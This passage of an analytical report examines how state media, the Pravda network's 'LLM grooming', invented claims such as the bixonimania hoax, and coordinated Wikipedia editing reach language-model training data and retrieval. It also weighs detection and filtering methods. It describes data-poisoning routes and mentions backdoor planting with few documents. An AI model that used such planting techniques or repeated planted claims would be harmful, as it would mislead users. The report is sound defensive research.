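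Each kind of evidence is weak on its own. For example, the legal model that Gracia tested was no more likely than a general model to prefer uncorrected errors, even though its training data included those errors.

### Chinese state media in the training data

In *State media control influences large language models*, published in Nature, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to supply all four kinds of evidence with six studies, five of them about China. They started from two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One has 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to scripts written by the central government. The other has 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. The scripts are a coordinated effort to steer human readers, and Waight and colleagues believe that any influence on models has so far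 been unintentional.

Their first study looked for this text in CulturaX, an open multilingual training set derived from Common Crawl, which has about 189 million documents in Chinese. They compared documents by the five-word sequences they share:

similarity = a · b ÷ ( |a| × |b| ),

where a and b list how often each sequence occurs in the two documents. They counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. Suppose an article has 100 different five-word sequences, and a web page with 2,500 includes the whole article among its advertisements and comments. The score is 100 ÷ (10 × 50) = 0.2, so the page just counts.

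Over 3.1 million documents matched, 1.64% of the Chinese text. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. Among documents about football or the weather, it was close to the overall rate. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss the other 88%.

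When Waight and colleagues searched for copies of state text and Wikipedia text in the same way, starting from collections of similar size, they found 12 times as many matches for the state text. This is a fairer comparison than their other one, in which 1.64% is about 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia (0.0402%). The 41-fold figure counts copies of state text anywhere on the web, but Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site. The gap may be smaller than 12-fold in a finished model's training data, because many developers add a separate Wikipedia snapshot and repeat it.

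### From memorised phrases to changed answers

CulturaX is public, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose their training data. In the second study, the researchers therefore picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases most distinctive of state-coordinated text, gave commercial models the first ten words of each, and checked whether the models could supply the rest, counting near copies as matches. Five models from the two companies completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as high a rate as for phrases typical of other Chinese web text.

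Official language is formulaic, so a model might correctly predict the end of a phrase it had never seen. The researchers checked for this and found the state phrases less predictable than the comparison phrases. The result is good evidence that the models had trained on this wording, but weaker evidence that they had trained on the state's articles, since critics and foreign newspapers also quote official phrases.

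The third study tested whether such text changes answers. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an open model with very little Chinese in its training data, and continued its pretraining on one of three kinds of Chinese text:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length
- ordinary documents from CulturaX, leaving out the matches

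The researchers saved a copy of the model after every 6,400 documents, up to 64,000, and trained each copy on the same English examples of how to answer questions. GPT-4o then compared each copy's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a model trained without the Chinese text. The copy trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change.

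The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, though less so, so part of the effect comes from training on Chinese text of any kind. The difference between scripted and unscripted news is more informative, because both came from state-controlled media and covered similar events. The model trained on 64,000 CulturaX documents answered yes when asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. The one trained on unscripted news answered that the system is a hybrid, and the one trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy.

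The 80% is a count of which answer was more favourable, so it does not show how large the change was. It also comes from training in which every document was a scripted article, whereas in CulturaX about one Chinese document in 61 matched state text. The researchers acknowledge that the scripted articles came last in training, which probably strengthened their effect, and that they do not know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training. Repeating the experiment on the newer Llama 3.1 did not remove these differences. A more direct test would be to train one model on the Chinese part of CulturaX and another on the same text without the 3.1 million matching documents, which would measure the effect of the state text at its actual share.

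### Asking the same question in two languages

In the experiment, training on scripted news affected answers most when the questions were in Chinese. The effect was smaller in Japanese and smaller still in Korean, which share fewer tokens with simplified Chinese. The researchers could then test the prediction that commercial models, if trained on the same text, would describe the Chinese government more favorably in Chinese than in English.

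In the fourth study, the researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages. They translated the answers so that each pair appeared in one language, which hid the language each question had been asked in. Nine research assistants then chose the answer in each pair that reflected better on the subject. They picked the answer to the Chinese question 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time for other questions. The researchers had preregistered this test.

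They extended it to more models with a language model as the judge.

| Model | Answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

Each company's own model judged that company's answers, but correcting the results with a sample of human judgements changed them little. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese. Answers about the United Kingdom and the United States showed no clear pattern.

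The fifth study replaced the researchers' questions with ones that real people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the questions mentioned Xi or the Communist Party. The models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

These comparisons show that the slant exists in products people use, but not that scripted articles cause it. People who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English, even without state direction. Censorship could also produce the pattern by removing criticism from the Chinese web. That would still be state control of the media, but a developer could not undo it by deleting propaganda, because doing so would not restore the removed criticism.

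In the sixth study, Waight and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their official language's speakers, so that one government's media would dominate the text in that language. They used 4,941 prompts to ask about each country's institutions and leaders in English and in the local language, and compared the results with a press freedom index. Answers in the local language tended to favour the government more, relative to answers in English, in countries with less press freedom. The result held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison, and the trend did not appear for questions about the United States and China.

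This is a correlation across 37 countries, and press freedom is correlated with many other things. Turkmenistan and Tajikistan, for example, have little press freedom but also little online text in their languages, and a model might give blander and more polite answers in a language when it was trained on little text in it. The researchers expect state media to have more influence in such languages, so the amount of text could be part of how state media affects models' answers, or it could be a separate explanation for the correlation.

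Waight and colleagues write that "no single piece of evidence is decisive on its own" and argue that media control is the best explanation for all six results together. They concede that their two collections capture only part of what the Chinese state does to the media, and that nobody can observe how a commercial model would have answered without that influence. They ran the tests reported in the paper between late 2023 and early 2025, though they have repeated some on newer models. Their evidence makes it likely that state control of the media affects what models say in Chinese, but it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from scripted text, as opposed to censorship and the rest of the Chinese web.

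### State media in web crawls

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* measures how much state media reaches training sets in other languages. The study searched FineWeb and its multilingual successor for sites listed in State Media Monitor, a database that rates how far governments control the outlets they own or fund. It found 118 million articles in 114 languages. In English, the share of state media pages that came from editorially controlled outlets, such as Russia's RT, rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The rest came from independent public broadcasters such as the BBC.

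State media of both kinds stayed well below 1% of all pages, so that does not amount to a large volume of propaganda. Multiplying the two shares gives a better idea of what changed.

| Share of English web pages | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All state media | 0.36% | 0.19% |
| Controlled outlets | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent outlets | 0.22% | 0.01% |

Controlled outlets' presence in the dataset grew only slightly over the whole period, while independent outlets almost disappeared from it. The change came in two abrupt shifts. In 2016 the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled. From late 2024 the number from independent outlets fell several-fold, which the dataset's makers attribute to publishers blocking web crawlers.

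The labels exaggerate the trend somewhat because they describe each outlet's status in 2025. That year, the database reclassified the U.S. Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, from independent to controlled. Controlled outlets from the United States account for about 9.2 million of the English pages, more than Russia's 8.3 million. With 2022 labels, the controlled share still rises from 33% to 82%, so most of the increase remains.

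State media's share of all web pages also understates its importance for political questions, since most pages have nothing to do with politics. In languages with little text online, state media supplied a large share of the pages, including 17.8% in Uyghur, 8.3% in Turkmen and 7.8% in Belarusian. A high share doesn't necessarily mean propaganda, since the 7.7% in Norwegian Nynorsk came entirely from independent outlets.

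For Chinese, the figure was only 0.2%, far below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found by comparing text. The difference in method could explain the gap. Only 12% of their matches in CulturaX were on known government or news sites, and 12% of 1.64% is about 0.2%. This agreement may be luck, since the datasets and lists of sites differ, but a count of official sites clearly misses text that other sites have copied.

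#### Which publishers block crawlers

A website can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away. Compliance is voluntary, though tests in 2025 found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl respected these requests. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) compared the robots.txt files of 3,668 news outlets with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades outlets for accuracy. OpenAI's training crawler was blocked by 55.4% of the outlets rated high for factual reporting, compared with 3.7% of those rated low.

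Reliable publishers have more reason to block crawlers because they sell their articles, while propagandists want theirs copied as widely as possible. Blocking therefore shifts new crawls towards unreliable text even if nobody publishes more of it. Between FineWeb's 2020 and 2025 releases, the share of text from highly rated outlets fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the share of FineWeb scoring well on an automatic test of educational quality rose slightly, so the loss of text from highly rated outlets seems to affect news more than general knowledge.

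The effect on a model depends on what other data its developer uses. Older crawls still contain articles from publishers that now block crawlers. Some publishers, including the Washington Post and Le Monde, block most AI crawlers but allow OpenAI's under a licence. A small developer that relies on recent open crawls probably loses the most.

State media can also influence an answer through retrieval. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* asked four models from 2024 which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, and supplied articles from the claimants' state media. Agreement with Wikipedia fell in 8 of 16 set-ups, rose in 2 and stayed about the same in 6. Supplying Wikipedia articles instead raised agreement in 7 of 8 set-ups, as expected, since the answers were scored against Wikipedia. Articles that state media had written in English for foreign readers made a model's answers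 differ most between languages.

### The Pravda network

The clearest suspected case of text planted for models is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. A French government agency exposed it in February 2024, when it had over 190 sites. The network published 3.6 million articles that year, according to the American Sunlight Project, a group that campaigns against disinformation. In February 2025, the project warned that the network seemed aimed more at chatbots than human readers, as Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported. The project calls this tactic "LLM grooming".

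The network's pages have reached Common Crawl, a source of raw material for training. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), counted 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site there in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Each monthly crawl holds about 2 billion pages, so even if a single crawl contained all 40,000, they would be one page in 50,000. They could still influence what a model says about a subject that hardly anyone else writes about.

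There is no comparable evidence that a model has memorised them. DFRLab tested the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, giving it the opening of an article to see whether it would write the rest. But its training data ends in December 2023, before most of the network's articles existed. The lab therefore tried older propaganda:

| Source | In Common Crawl | Result with Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| An RT article on supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Reproduced almost word for word |
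| Reliable Russian News, a site in Russia's Doppelgänger campaign | Nearly 10,000 pages | Not reproduced |
| Glassbridge, a group of pro-China news sites | Pages without their text | Not reproduced |
| A Chinese state broadcaster's press release on Glassbridge-linked sites | Yes | Reproduced almost word for word |

The Glassbridge failure was accidental. Glassbridge's pages load their articles with a script that Common Crawl's crawler does not run, so the archive saved empty pages. The press releases did not need the script, so the crawler could save their text.

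DFRLab is right that a page in Common Crawl may not be used in training, but the Doppelgänger result, from which it draws this conclusion, cannot show that Meta left the pages out. Models memorise mainly text that is repeated in their training data, so a model could train on 10,000 different articles once each without being able to recite any of them. The RT result shows that the model had memorised the article. It does not show that the article changed the model's answers, because a model can recite an article about secret laboratories and still generate answers that deny the laboratories exist.

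The lab nevertheless states that training data "has already been compromised" and cites Souly and colleagues' finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor. But nothing contradicted those documents, whereas many sources contradict claims about the war in Ukraine.

To measure the network's effect, someone would have to compare a model trained with its pages to one trained without them. *TildeOpen LLM (2026)* describes a model of the second kind, built for 34 European languages. Its developers removed the network's sites from the training data, along with other Russian outlets under EU sanctions. But they did not train a version that kept the sites, and they have not tested the model for political bias.

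#### Links on Wikipedia

The network could also reach models through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports that in early 2025 Wikipedia had 1,907 links to 162 of the network's sites, on 1,672 pages in 44 language editions. The Russian and Ukrainian editions together had 1,502 of the links, and the English edition had 133. Many of the links pointed to crimea-news.com, one of the network's oldest sites.

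DFRLab sees signs of strategy in the timing and subjects of the links, but the counts do not show who added them or why. Many of those on the Ukrainian edition are in articles about Russian losses, an unlikely subject for a Kremlin propagandist to choose. Editors there may simply have cited the first local news page they found.

The links also matter less to a model than the sentences they support. A researcher could collect those sentences from the 1,672 pages, identify the false or slanted ones, and ask models about them closed-book. If a false claim appeared on Wikipedia with a Pravda link as its only source, it would have been much more likely to reach training data through Wikipedia than through the network's own sites.

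### Deliberate manipulation or missing coverage

In March 2025, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on the network's false claims and reported that 33% of their answers repeated the claims. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a reply published in the Harvard Misinformation Review that October, found a rate of 5%. It argues that chatbots cite the network mainly because of "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing.

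For the reply, researchers in Manchester and Bern put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok on 22 April 2025, using four separate sessions of each chatbot in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 supported a false claim and 34 cited a Pravda site. Only four did both, using the site to support the claim. Most of the other 30 answers that cited a Pravda site called the claim unverified or linked it to disinformation, but about a third presented the site as one side of conflicting reports.

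All 34 citations came from narrow prompts. NewsGuard's own prompts produced 14 of them, and the other 20 came from prompts the researchers wrote to match obscure Pravda stories, such as ones about biological laboratories in Armenia. The reply also criticises NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts or scoring rules, for choosing obscure questions, and for counting answers that mentioned a claim to debunk it.

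The reply is persuasive about how seldom ordinary users would meet this material, but less so about the cause. It argues that successful grooming would produce citations for all kinds of prompts, so citations for obscure ones alone point to missing coverage. But a propagandist who understood chatbots would target the subjects that nobody else covers. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, describes grooming as an attempt to exploit such data voids. The sample is also thin, because only three of the 13 prompts concerned widely debunked claims, and repeating the prompts in 32 sessions does not make them more varied.

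Neither audit tested whether the models had learned false claims in training. A chatbot that cites a web page has usually just retrieved it, so the citations show what its search found. The same is true of later tests. NewsGuard's *Two data filters appear able to protect LLMs from Russian infection* reports that leading chatbots repeated false narratives 20% of the time. In one example, several chatbots said a false story about the German chancellor was true and cited Pravda articles. NewsGuard has an interest in this result because it was testing its own filters against these chatbots.

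In July 2026 NewsGuard worked with NPR, the American public broadcaster, on a test that used a better comparison, ordinary search engines. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes 30 questions about 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. Six chatbots with web access debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. They left the narratives unchallenged less often than the search engines, which failed if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than the links. All the narratives had first appeared since December 2025, so the chatbots must have relied heavily on what they could find online.

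Several further tests would help distinguish between the two explanations. In this table, "changed the models" means the network's text has altered their weights.

| Test | Expected if missing coverage explains the answers | Expected if the network has changed the models |
|---|---|---|
| Ask closed-book | The false claim mostly disappears | The false claim remains |
| Compare a developer's models from before and after the network's growth in Common Crawl, closed-book | Little difference | The newer model accepts more of the network's claims |
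| Publish a reliable article on the subject, then ask with search on and off | The error soon disappears with search on | The error remains with search off until the developer retrains the model |
| Ask closed-book about equally obscure false claims that the network never published | The model accepts them about as often | The model accepts them less often |

The last test matters because chatbots sometimes agree with a false premise that no website has ever stated.

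Flooding the web could also work through search alone, by crowding out other results. To test that, a researcher could compare claims the network published once with claims it published hundreds of times, on subjects with equally little coverage elsewhere. If the chatbots repeat both equally often, one article is enough when there is little other coverage, and publishing hundreds more has no added effect.

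*Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* offers some evidence that coverage affects models' weights as well as their search results. It found that models rejected 93% of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had debunked, compared with 76% of the others. When a fact-check was old enough to be in a model's training data, the model tended to echo its vocabulary. The researchers describe this part of the analysis as exploratory. Fact-checkers also tend to choose prominent claims, which other journalists debunk too. Still, if a few corrections in the training data can teach a model to reject a claim, the model might also learn to accept a claim that is repeated there without correction.

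Leaked plans from the Social Design Agency, the Russian company that US authorities hold responsible for Doppelgänger, include imitation reference sites. The plans are good evidence that the company intended to borrow the authority of encyclopedias, but they do not show that any such site entered a training set or changed a model's answer. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* also warns that Russian campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, so a contractor's plans are a poor guide even to its influence on human readers.

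### An invented disease

Planted text is easier to trace when its subject is newly invented. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and colleagues made up bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly caused by screens. They described it in two blog posts and two papers on a preprint server, which hosts research that has not been peer reviewed. They wanted to leave "breadcrumbs" that would show how information passes through an AI system, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

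By April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it. Some of these responses answered questions that described the symptoms without naming the disease. Other scientists later cited the papers, although one paper stated that it was made up and the acknowledgements thanked a colleague aboard the Starship Enterprise.

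The experiment shows that a few pages can put a false claim into chatbots' answers. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström presents it as a lesson about training too, but the dates make retrieval the likelier explanation for the first answers. The text had been online for at most a few months, usually too short a time for retraining, and Copilot routinely searched the web. Thomas Germain's hot-dog ranking also reached chatbots through retrieval, within a day.

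Some of the answers may instead have been invented, since a model asked about an unfamiliar disease can make up a description from the name and the wording of the question. That would not explain why a chatbot volunteered the name to someone who had only described symptoms. Training is a plausible source of answers given a year or more later, because by then the papers and the articles citing them could have been in a new model's data.

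A test with search turned off could have distinguished these explanations at the time. The tester would have asked the model about bixonimania and several equally medical-sounding names that had never appeared online, and put the same questions to a model trained before 2024. If only the newer model described bixonimania as the papers did, and neither model could describe the other names consistently, training would be the best explanation.

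It is too late to run that test cleanly on current models. Bixonimania now has its own Wikipedia page, and many news stories have explained the hoax. A model trained on them may give the disease's name and symptoms and describe it as fictional, even if it never trained on the original papers. To repeat the experiment, a researcher would need to invent several diseases, publish only some of them, and keep all the names private until the next models have been released and tested.

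## Separating corrections from coordinated steering before training

Bixonimania was false, so a developer who checked it against the medical literature could have kept it out of a training set. That check would not catch edits that are true, properly sourced and within Wikipedia's rules, but chosen to serve a cause. The animal welfare campaign described earlier is one example. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026), which gives AI agents Wikipedia edits to investigate, includes another. An account with ties to a drug company has reworded a sourced antitrust fine as a "negotiated agreement". The new wording looks plausible, and the evidence against it is the editor's affiliation. In a different task, an automatic filter has flagged an accurate, well-sourced edit about a cartel, and the agent should leave the edit alone.

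A developer therefore has to ask two questions and test them separately: is the claim supported, and was the editing organised?

| | Editors acted separately | Editors were organised |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim supported** | Accept it. Most corrections belong here | Keep the claim, then check what the group removed or left out |
| **Claim not supported** | Reject it. Most of these are mistakes or lone hoaxes | Reject it, then check the group's other edits |

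University classes and volunteer projects also organise their editing, usually in the open, so organisation is not a fault in itself. A class that improves articles on bridges and a firm that makes an inquiry into a cracked bridge harder to find would both fall in the top right cell. To tell them apart, someone has to check whether the whole set of edits consistently favours one side.

### What each signal catches

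#### Revert risk

Wikimedia's revert-risk models estimate the probability that other editors will undo an edit. *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) describes one trained on 47 language editions. It uses the changed text, the type and size of the change, and details about the editor. In the test data, editors had reverted about 7% of the edits. At a setting that caught three-quarters of the reverted edits, 28% of the flagged edits had been reverted.

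The model's accuracy varies a lot between languages. Wikimedia Phabricator's *AI/ML Infrastructure Request* gives results for edits made between August 2024 and September 2025. Wikimedia set the threshold in each edition so the model flagged about 15% of edits that nobody had reverted.

| Edition | Edits that editors reverted | Share of those caught | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
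| Norwegian | 6.0% | 92% | 28% |
| German | 4.0% | 80% | 18% |
| Malay | 7.6% | 30% | 14% |
| Japanese | 2.7% | 56% | 9% |
| Urdu | 0.2% | 80% | 1% |

The model flagged the same share of reverted edits in Urdu as in German. But Urdu editors revert so rarely that 99% of the Urdu edits it flagged had not been reverted.

Even a perfect revert-risk model would be poor at detecting steering, because paid editors try to write edits that others won't revert. Trokhymovych and colleagues also filtered edit wars out of their data, since software can't easily tell which side is acting in good faith. As a result, the model learned least from the disputes where steering is most likely. It also doesn't score new pages, so it would miss a hoax created as a new article.

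The scores depend heavily on who made the edit. The multilingual model flagged anonymous edits 9.5 times as often as those of registered users, although editors reverted them only 7.9 times as often. ORES, the older system, flagged them 20 times as often. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025) reports a similar problem on Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of structured facts. The fairest system tested there ignored the editor's identity, but the developers chose another for its balance of fairness and accuracy. A developer who filters training text by these scores will lose some corrections from newcomers, which could include a niece's correction to Odile Varnestad's birth year.

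#### Survival through later revisions

Text that stays in place while many people edit around it has passed a kind of review. The best measurements of this signal concern sources. *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia* (D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues, 2024) predicted whether a website was reliable from how editors treated links to it. Two of the most useful clues were how long a link stayed in an article and how often registered editors were the ones to remove it.

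In English articles on climate change, the model caught 83% of the unreliable sites, and 83% of the sites it flagged were unreliable. On a measure that combines these two rates, where 1 is perfect, it scored about 0.80 in the largest language editions and 0.65 in medium-sized ones. These are good results, but the sample was nearly balanced between reliable and unreliable sites, and the share of correct flags would be lower in a collection with few bad sites. The reliability ratings also came from a list that English Wikipedia's editors maintain, so the model predicts their opinion of a whole website, not whether a single claim is true.

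No comparable measurement seems to exist for passages of text. One should count the later revisions by unconnected editors that a passage survives, as well as the days. If the wrong birth year stays on Varnestad's page for seven months and nobody else edits the article, its survival is almost no evidence of accuracy. Survival is also completely unreliable as evidence in an edition like the Croatian Wikipedia before 2020, where the slanted text was what lasted.

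#### Linked accounts

Wikipedia administrators investigate suspected sockpuppets by hand, using arguments from other editors and sometimes technical logs that outsiders can't see. Raszewski and De Kock (2025), in *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning*, tried to help by matching writing style. For each past investigation, they trained a classifier on the edit summaries of the most active account. They then tested whether it could distinguish the linked accounts' edits from other people's edits to the same articles in the same period.

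The detector caught 71% of the sockpuppet edits, and 69% of its flags were right. About a third of the edits in the data came from sockpuppets, so it wrongly flagged roughly 16% of the other edits. At the same error rates, about 4% of its flags would be right in a collection where sockpuppets made 1% of the edits.

The method works less well when summaries are short or conventional, and nearly a quarter of the edits had no summary. A puppeteer could also avoid detection by having a language model rewrite the summaries. Raszewski and De Kock add that some people have good reasons for a second account, such as safety when they edit political articles. They conclude that the method can support human investigators but cannot replace them. The method is also designed to detect one person using several accounts, so it would miss a firm whose employees each use their own account.

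The timing of edits can expose a group like that. In another task in *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?*, three accounts revise the same article about a disaster within a short period, but an agent cannot see this from the article itself. A concentration of edits during working hours is a broader clue. *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues, 2025) examines Ruwiki, a copy of the Russian Wikipedia that its own editors alter to comply with Russian law. It reports that 53% of Ruwiki's edits came on weekdays between 8:00 and 17:00 UTC, compared with 40% on the Russian Wikipedia.

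That difference is clear across a whole site but nearly useless for judging a single account, because many honest people edit from the office and a gap over a few edits could easily be chance. Out of 20 edits, an account with the ordinary pattern would make about 8 in those hours, and one with Ruwiki's pattern would make about 11.

#### Sources and other language editions

Checking the dates and independence of sources catches circular citation, as described earlier. Looking at many pages together can also reveal a change in the kinds of sources cited. Ruwiki's editors, for example, often added links to Russian government sites and deleted links to EU and Ukrainian government sites. A developer could detect this pattern without judging individual sentences. Neither check catches a campaign that cites respectable, independent newspapers, and neither seems to have published error rates.

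Another check is to compare articles across language editions. This would have exposed the Croatian articles on the Ustaše, which differed from accounts elsewhere. But agreement between editions is independent evidence only if their editors worked from different sources. The machine-assisted Korean articles that Song and colleagues studied, for example, may agree with the English ones only because editors translated them.

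A claim's absence from other language editions means even less, because their coverage differs so much. When Martin and Van Durme added facts from other languages to English articles, the articles grew to 2.3 times their original length on average, so it is quite normal for a claim to appear in only one edition.

### Responses and their costs

The mildest response is to wait for a holding period, as described earlier, but this delays every correction by the length of that period.

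A developer could instead use whichever version of a statement has stood longest. This works well for Varnestad's birth year, since the article gave 1947 for years and 1974 for only seven months. But an old error could outlast its correction by years under this rule. If the article had said 1974 since June 2015 and an editor had corrected it in June 2023, the correct year would not become the longest-standing version until June 2031. The rule also rejects real changes in the world, such as a death or an election, unless the developer exempts them.

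The result of comparing several snapshots depends on their dates. Twelve monthly snapshots from December 2022 to November 2023 would include seven with 1974 and five with 1947, so a majority vote would pick 1974, the wrong year. A vote among three snapshots from October 2022, April 2023 and October 2023 would pick 1947 by two to one. Widely spaced snapshots are better at exposing temporary errors, but they make the developer slower to accept a correction.

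Giving doubtful text less weight keeps it in the training data, but for obscure facts the effect may be the same as removing it. Soofi S trained on the average English Wikipedia article about six times. If a developer cut that to three for one article, the model might forget the article's contents between passes. Lower weight also does little against a false claim that appears in every copy of the article.

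Excluding whole domains takes little effort and is easy to explain, but it misses copies on other sites, which accounted for most of the Chinese state media text in CulturaX. It also removes any accurate reporting the blocked sites carried.

When people disagree in good faith, the best response is often to keep both views and say who holds each. A biography can state that someone was born in Tallinn, which the Soviet Union then administered and which Estonia and many other countries regarded as occupied. This takes more words than picking a label, and it rewards campaigners who can make a settled matter look disputed, so it should require real evidence on both sides. For example, 1974 should not get equal standing with 1947 just because both have appeared on the page.

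### Propaganda filtering in TildeOpen

*TildeOpen LLM* describes how developers at the Latvian company Tilde used blocklists to exclude the Pravda network, other sanctioned outlets, and sites restricted by Latvia's media regulator. The developers regard these exclusions as a legal obligation. They then examined the remaining Russian text and still found a good deal of anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian propaganda.

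They then used a standard method to sort the Russian documents into 200 clusters according to the words that tend to occur together. They chose to delete the clusters with keywords about geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

The argument for doing this only in Russian is that Russian law suppresses one side. Public opposition to the war in Ukraine can bring up to 15 years in prison, and a 2023 law tightened restrictions on speech about LGBT subjects. Russian web pages on these topics therefore lean towards the state's position, largely regardless of what Russian speakers think. The developers argue that their other languages come from places where people can disagree in public.

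This is a fair description of the problem, but the filter selects documents by subject. It does not test whether a claim is supported or whether anyone organised its publication. An essay against the war by a Russian journalist in exile uses much the same vocabulary as an article in favour of it, so the two would probably fall in the same cluster and be deleted together. A harmless page about a medieval battle might be deleted with them. The developers do not report how many of the deleted documents were propaganda, so the filter's error rate is unknown.

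The deletion also means the model must answer questions in Russian about the war largely from text in other languages, and facts learned in one language do not always carry over to another. A more selective filter could have kept Russian-language text from independent outlets abroad, which would have supplied some of the missing perspective.

*TildeOpen LLM* acknowledges that strict filtering may have removed social and cultural nuance, for instance from forums, and that the model may still produce Russian propaganda. Training an unfiltered version for comparison was too expensive, so it is unknown how much the filter changed the model's answers. The developers published the filtering rule and their reasons for it, which is more than most developers do.

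### Why most flags are wrong

When steering is rare, most of the passages that a seemingly accurate detector flags can be legitimate. Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 changed passages, of which 1,000 are steered. A detector that catches 90% of the steered passages and raises a false alarm on 2% of the legitimate ones would flag 900 steered passages and 19,980 legitimate ones.

| | Steered | Legitimate |
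|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 19,980 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 979,020 |

Only 900 of the 20,880 flags are right, or about 4%. In general,

share of flags that are right = p × c ÷ ( p × c + (1 − p) × f ),

where p is the share of passages that are steered, c is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is its false alarm rate. Nobody knows the real value of p. If it were one in a hundred instead of one in a thousand, the same detector would be right 31% of the time.

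#### Automatic removal

If the developer automatically rejects every flagged change, it removes 90% of the steering but also 2% of the legitimate changes. False alarms are likely to cluster in the subjects that campaigners care about, because honest edits there look most like steering. If all 19,980 false alarms fell among 50,000 changes on contested political subjects, the filter would reject about 40% of those changes. The rejected changes would include corrections, and the training set would keep the errors they fixed.

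Wikimedia applies a much stricter standard when no human checks the result. A plan on Wikimedia Phabricator for Automoderator, a tool that automatically reverts likely vandalism, sets a target of 90% correct reverts. A separate task there estimates a false positive rate of about 1%. The 15% rate in the table of language editions was for a list of edits for people to review.

To reach 90% in the steering example, the detector could raise only 100 false alarms among 999,000 legitimate passages, a rate of 0.01%, which is 200 times lower than the assumed detector's. Mistakes are also harder to repair in a training set than on Wikipedia. An editor who disagrees with Automoderator can see and undo its edit, while someone whose correction a developer has filtered out will probably never find out.

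#### Human review

Having people review the flags is safer but slow. At ten minutes per flag, 20,880 flags would take 3,480 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person. Reviewers would read about 23 passages for each steered one they found. Ten minutes is optimistic, because showing that several accounts worked together can take much longer.

If reviewers recognise 90% of the steered passages that reach them and mistakenly reject 5% of the legitimate ones, they will reject 810 steered passages and 999 legitimate ones. After two years of careful work, more than half of the passages they reject would still be legitimate.

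The most useful improvement is to start from a smaller pool in which steering is more common. Suppose Wikipedia has banned a network of paid accounts, and 500 of the 5,000 passages they wrote are steered. The same detector would flag 450 of the steered passages and 90 of the legitimate ones, so 83% of its flags would be correct. Reviewers could also examine each network's edits together, which makes a consistent slant easier to see. But this approach finds nothing outside the pool, so it would miss any network that nobody has noticed.

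### Who should decide

Wikipedia's editors are well placed to separate corrections from coordinated steering. They can see who changed what and when, they can question one another on discussion pages, and some administrators have access to technical logs. Many of them know an article's subject or read its language. Their decisions are public, and other editors can overturn them. A developer's data team usually works with plain text, in private, and has no one to appeal to. If ten developers each screened Wikipedia separately, they would repeat the same work and reach different results.

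The argument for developers stepping in is that Wikipedia's editors sometimes fail and can't fix much of the problem. One group controlled the Croatian Wikipedia for about nine years. Editors can't correct mirrors or old crawls, and Wikipedia's rules don't forbid every true but selective edit. Developers also can't avoid making editorial choices, even if they don't screen for steering. Soofi S's developers decided how many times to train it on Wikipedia, and Olmo 3's developers decided which copy of a duplicated page to keep.

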